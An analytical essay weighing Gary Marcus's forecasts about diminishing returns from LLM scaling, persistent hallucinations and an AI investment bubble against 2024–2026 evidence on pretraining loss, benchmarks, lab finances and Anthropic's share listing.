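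There are reasons to be cautious about the chart. OpenAI concedes that the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. The chart plots loss against date, but Raschka wanted to see it plotted against the computing power used in training, which would settle the question of returns.

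Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

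### Algorithms and computing power

Pretraining loss also does not capture much of what happened. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, scored on the company's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

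The models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, respectively, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score.

Jared Kaplan, who wrote the reply, had worked on the 2020 power law and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautioned that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

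This partly supports Marcus, because it means that adding computing power was not the main cause of progress. But a better algorithm produces a better model with the same computing power. Returns to computing power can therefore diminish under every algorithm while models keep improving, because developers keep adopting better algorithms.

Computing power still mattered too. Kaplan still ranks it as perhaps the most important resource for research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. If spending quadruples each year while the frontier gains 14 points, each further point comes with a rise of about 10% in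 annual spending, and ten points with a rise of about 170%. This is only a rough guide, because much of that money goes on serving customers, but it is consistent with steady progress at a rising cost.

Even that conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, so nobody can say whether one gain is bigger than another. METR's time horizon, for example, grew about 44-fold between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.5, a period in which spending that quadruples yearly would grow about tenfold. Returns per dollar therefore diminished when measured in ECI points but increased when measured in minutes of human work. Whether Marcus was right about returns depends on what counts as a unit of improvement.

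A panel of experts convened by Stanford took a gloomier view in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models is too expensive. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports parts of this. It reports that synthetic data had still not replaced real data in pretraining, and that reported parameter counts had stayed near a trillion for three years, though the leading companies no longer report theirs. But the computing power used for training had kept rising.

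The panel is persuasive on cost. Its argument about pretraining was unluckily timed, because OpenAI published its loss figures twelve days later. Giving models more time to reason is also a way of using more computing power.

### Did new methods prove Marcus right?

Marcus had long predicted trouble for the old method and called for new ones. In his interview with Hoffmann, he proposed combining neural networks with classical AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as a successful hybrid. In his "CONFIRMED" post, he blamed hallucinations on systems' lack of explicit facts and "explicit tools to reason over those facts".

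On this view, events after 2024 vindicate Marcus. Pretraining alone had disappointed, and progress resumed when developers added reinforcement learning and let models use symbolic tools such as code interpreters and Lean. OpenAI itself presented reasoning as a second paradigm alongside pretraining. Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the argument especially well, because Alpöge found it with Claude, which is a neural network, and every step was checked by Lean, which is a classical program.

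The reply is that these systems are still LLMs, and that reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model to start from. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining, and OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The new methods also use more computing power, both in training and in generating each long answer.

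Marcus has a stronger case on tools than on reasoning training. A model that calls a proof checker is a hybrid in the ordinary sense, and he was asking for hybrids when, he complained, investors would fund only LLMs. But developers got the gains from reasoning training by further training the LLMs they already had, while his April 2024 post suggested that reliable AI might mean going back to the drawing board. He also didn't welcome reasoning models as the change he had asked for. In April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, he was still writing that "LLMs are not the way".

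## Did the errors persist, and did the industry suffer?

Marcus wanted an alternative to LLMs mainly because he expected them to keep making things up. His April 2024 forecast of a financial correction rested partly on that expectation. LLMs still make things up, but whether they do so less often depends on what one counts.

### Counting hallucinations

Sceptics often cite a result from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). OpenAI tested its models on PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people. The reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, its more capable successor o3 on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right as well as more wrong. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3.

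Four months later, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement reported a drop in errors. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With reasoning, they were about 80% less likely than o3's. This test is closer to ordinary use than PersonQA, but OpenAI ran it itself, o3 was an easy model to beat, and web search lets a model look up facts.

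The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed its AA-Omniscience test (November 2025) to measure a model's factual knowledge separately from its tendency to guess when it lacks the answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining to answer scores nothing, with totals scaled from −100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero at first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13. It answered just over half the questions correctly, but on the rest it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same rate, so the newer model made fewer false statements only because it got more questions right.

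These tests cover short questions and ordinary chat. They miss errors in long pieces of work, where one mistake can spoil everything after it, and they predate the models of 2026. In Epoch AI's November 2026 office trial, no model met the standard expected of an employee. The trial shows that models still fail at longer work, though it doesn't separate hallucinations from other failures. That month, Marcus complained in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that models remain poor at following instructions, but conceded that "there is an argument that things are improving".

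### The dispute with Scott Alexander

Marcus had argued about persistent errors before. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He argued that more text made the models better at matching patterns, and that anyone who wanted to could still make them fail. He offered to bet that he and a colleague could find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4.

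Alexander refused the bet because he expected Marcus to find failures, but he disagreed about what they prove. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He argued that nobody concludes from this that a five-year-old lacks some part of the mind that adults have, only that she runs the same processes less well. He suggested that pattern-matching might become a model of the world when a network is large enough and has seen enough data. He put the odds of this at close to even, and his main complaint was that Marcus treated the question as closed.

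Marcus's position is hard to refute, because whenever a new model fixes one error, he can point to another. But fixed errors are also weak evidence for Alexander's view, since Marcus published his examples and they may have entered later training data. A more informative test would count how many attempts an expert needs to find a failure in each successive model, using new questions, and compare the models with people on the same questions. If the number of attempts keeps rising, the fault is at least shrinking.

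Another way to test a skill is to change the conditions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes in New York until its directions were almost always valid. When they closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%. The street map implied by the network's routes also included impossible streets. This is the fault Marcus describes, though in a small network trained for one task. In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge" in which a system watches a film and answers questions about it. Using a newly released film would rule out memorised answers.

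Alexander also attached probabilities to some dated predictions. He gave a 97% chance that, before 2030, there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus met that condition in the April 2024 post when he called GPT-4 vastly better than GPT-3. Alexander gave only 66% to a prediction much closer to what the two men disagree about, that a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's.

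### OpenAI and WeWork

WeWork leased office buildings, rented the space out in small pieces and presented itself as a technology company. SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion in January 2019. When WeWork published its accounts that August to list its shares, investors balked at its losses and governance. The company withdrew the listing, and SoftBank rescued it in October at a valuation of about $8 billion.

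Marcus thought OpenAI could go the way of WeWork. Carrigan (2024), in *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?*, quotes his reasons from that summer, which included huge operating losses, competitors catching up, no GPT-5, and Meta giving similar technology away. Carrigan found the comparison overstated, because OpenAI had a remarkable if flawed product whereas WeWork had office space, but he took the financial argument seriously. Marcus was still making the comparison in September 2026. According to 龙's *AI空头”思考*, he said on a podcast that OpenAI expected to burn about $300 billion in three or four years and kept delaying its listing because it didn't want to publish its accounts.

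Investors disagreed with Marcus, valuing OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion in October 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the November 2026 valuation at $1.25 trillion, more than 14 times the $86 billion that Marcus had questioned. If OpenAI now lost as large a share of its value as WeWork did in 2019, it would still be worth about $210 billion. The WeWork comparison is very unlikely to hold for the $86 billion valuation, though it could still hold for the current one.

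OpenAI did have trouble getting that price. It had first sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by 2 December the company had extended the round and was struggling to close it. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion, up 77% in a year. But OpenAI had also cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion, which Marcus cited in October when he renewed the comparison in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026).

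### The companies on the list

In his April post, Marcus named four smaller companies as early signs of trouble. Ghost, which worked on self-driving cars, had already closed. Inflection had lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March, and carried on as a smaller business. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was struggling, but new investors put in about $80 million that June and installed a new chief executive. Because Ghost and Inflection had collapsed, or nearly, before Marcus wrote, they are poor tests of his forecast.

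The fourth case went badly for Marcus, who had called the coding system Devin "wildly-hyped" and mentioned a software engineer's doubts about it. Devin's maker, Cognition, was worth $48 billion in September 2026, according to its *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and its annualised revenue had risen from $492 million in May to almost $900 million. By December, Cognition (2026) reported more than $1.4 billion in revenue and a $78 billion valuation. The doubts may well have been fair to the Devin of 2024, and a valuation of about 55 times annualised revenue leaves plenty of room for disappointment, but customers are paying large and growing amounts for the product.

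### Growth and strain at Anthropic

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to list its shares, so outsiders can see its finances more clearly than OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue.

In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), Marcus cited rumours that generative AI's total revenue was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and warned that the money might never come. He was wrong about revenue. Three years later, the latest annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic totalled almost $120 billion.

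In his November post *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that the company had nearly $900 billion of future liabilities and had never made a profit, except possibly in one quarter that he considered heavily subsidised. Those liabilities equal about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments, which Deutscher puts at more than $665 billion, also equal about 13 years of its revenue. Both companies are betting on years of further growth, and neither could easily meet its commitments if sales levelled off.

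### What do the customers gain?

The labs' growth can last only if their customers gain from AI too. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, describes how *The GenAI Divide*, an MIT survey from August 2025, helped turn opinion Marcus's way. The survey reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no measurable effect on profit. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed about 300 public projects. That is a small sample for so precise a figure, and a pilot can show no effect on profit because it is new or because nobody measured it properly. The survey also found that employees at most of the companies were using personal chatbots for work, and the benefits of those would not appear in the results of an official pilot.

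Studies of particular jobs have found gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the gains were much larger for new staff than for experienced staff. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, so LLMs were already useful in that job before GPT-4. However, the study measured work done per hour, and a company that pays for the AI and then cuts its prices may keep little of the gain. Cognition cites a bigger payoff at Citi, where it says its product Devin cut spending on technology vendors by 30%, but a seller naturally picks its best customers as examples.

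The Stanford panel found no effect from AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Constantin quotes the panel as saying, "AI is not yet paying its way." This finding and the support-desk study can both be right, because a 15% gain in one kind of job is too small to see in national statistics.

Marcus thinks unreliability explains the missing returns, and it must explain some of them, since staff have to check work they cannot trust. He also cites the "Klarna effect", in which companies rehire people after making extravagant claims about AI. But cost seems to matter at least as much. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many business customers liked the coding tools and happily paid for them until the bills alarmed them. Some then set spending limits or moved part of the work to cheaper Chinese models. Customers who ration a product evidently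 find it useful, so their problem is the price more than the errors.

### The autumn sell-off

In his April post, Marcus expected valuations to fall if progress stalled and errors persisted. Futurism's *Road Block* quotes his argument that the sky-high valuations of companies such as OpenAI rested largely on the belief that continued scaling would turn LLMs into artificial general intelligence. He expected prices to drop once investors lost that belief.

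Share prices did fall in the autumn of 2026. On 13 November, Marcus reported six-month falls of 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. But AI progress continued. Claude Fable 5.2 had set its record on the ECI on 9 November, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November, during the sell-off.

Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives three causes for the stumble. Investors worried that spending on AI, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for the year, was not producing returns quickly enough. They also feared political obstacles to data centres, which US voters had just rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The third cause was turmoil at Nvidia after it lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

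The trouble at Nvidia mattered so much because the company had been financing its own customers, putting money into AI firms and computing suppliers that then bought its chips. *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) calls Nvidia the industry's "bank" and says that if a new chief executive lent less, some borrowers would be unable to pay. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) gives more weight to Nvidia's legal exposure over chip sales to Chinese front companies. Neither account concerns how fast LLMs improve.

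Only the worry about returns comes close to the April forecast, and it was widespread. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a November Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI. Unreliable models could be one reason for poor returns, so the sell-off gives some support to the "lingering errors" half of the forecast.

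By then Marcus was relying mostly on a different argument, which he had first made in August 2023. He argued that all the developers use similar methods and data, so none has a lasting technical advantage, and competition drives prices down until nobody makes much money. In June 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reported his warning that the big computing companies could end up with the small margins and high costs of airlines. This argument doesn't depend on progress stalling, and fast progress arguably makes the problem worse, because a new model has only months to earn back its cost before a rival passes it. The argument has also held up better than the April post, since the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands often since 2024 and the two largest developers still have no record of steady profits.

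Marcus was less accurate about timing. In April 2025 he suggested that the financial bubble might be bursting, but OpenAI's valuation then roughly quadrupled. In November 2026 he admitted that "hypey valuations persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". He nevertheless wrote on 16 November that it looked like "game over for the current AI bubble", and wondered whether Anthropic could still list its shares that Thursday.

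Anthropic did, and raised $93.5 billion, the most of any listing on record. The price then swung wildly.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic share price | Change from the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | +5% |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
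| 3 December, high | $123.18 | +48% |

The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the second day's from Reuters. The low and the rebound come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December high from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The shares rose 8.3% on 3 December to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

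On 13 November, Marcus had written that Anthropic once hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Reuters put the company's value at about $1.6 trillion, counting all potential shares, when the share price was $87.28. Counted the same way, the company was worth about $2.3 trillion at the December high.

Some of that demand may be weak evidence about Anthropic's business, because index funds have to buy the shares in their index whatever the price. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expects the company's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 to lift the shares further, and Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of them by the end of the year.
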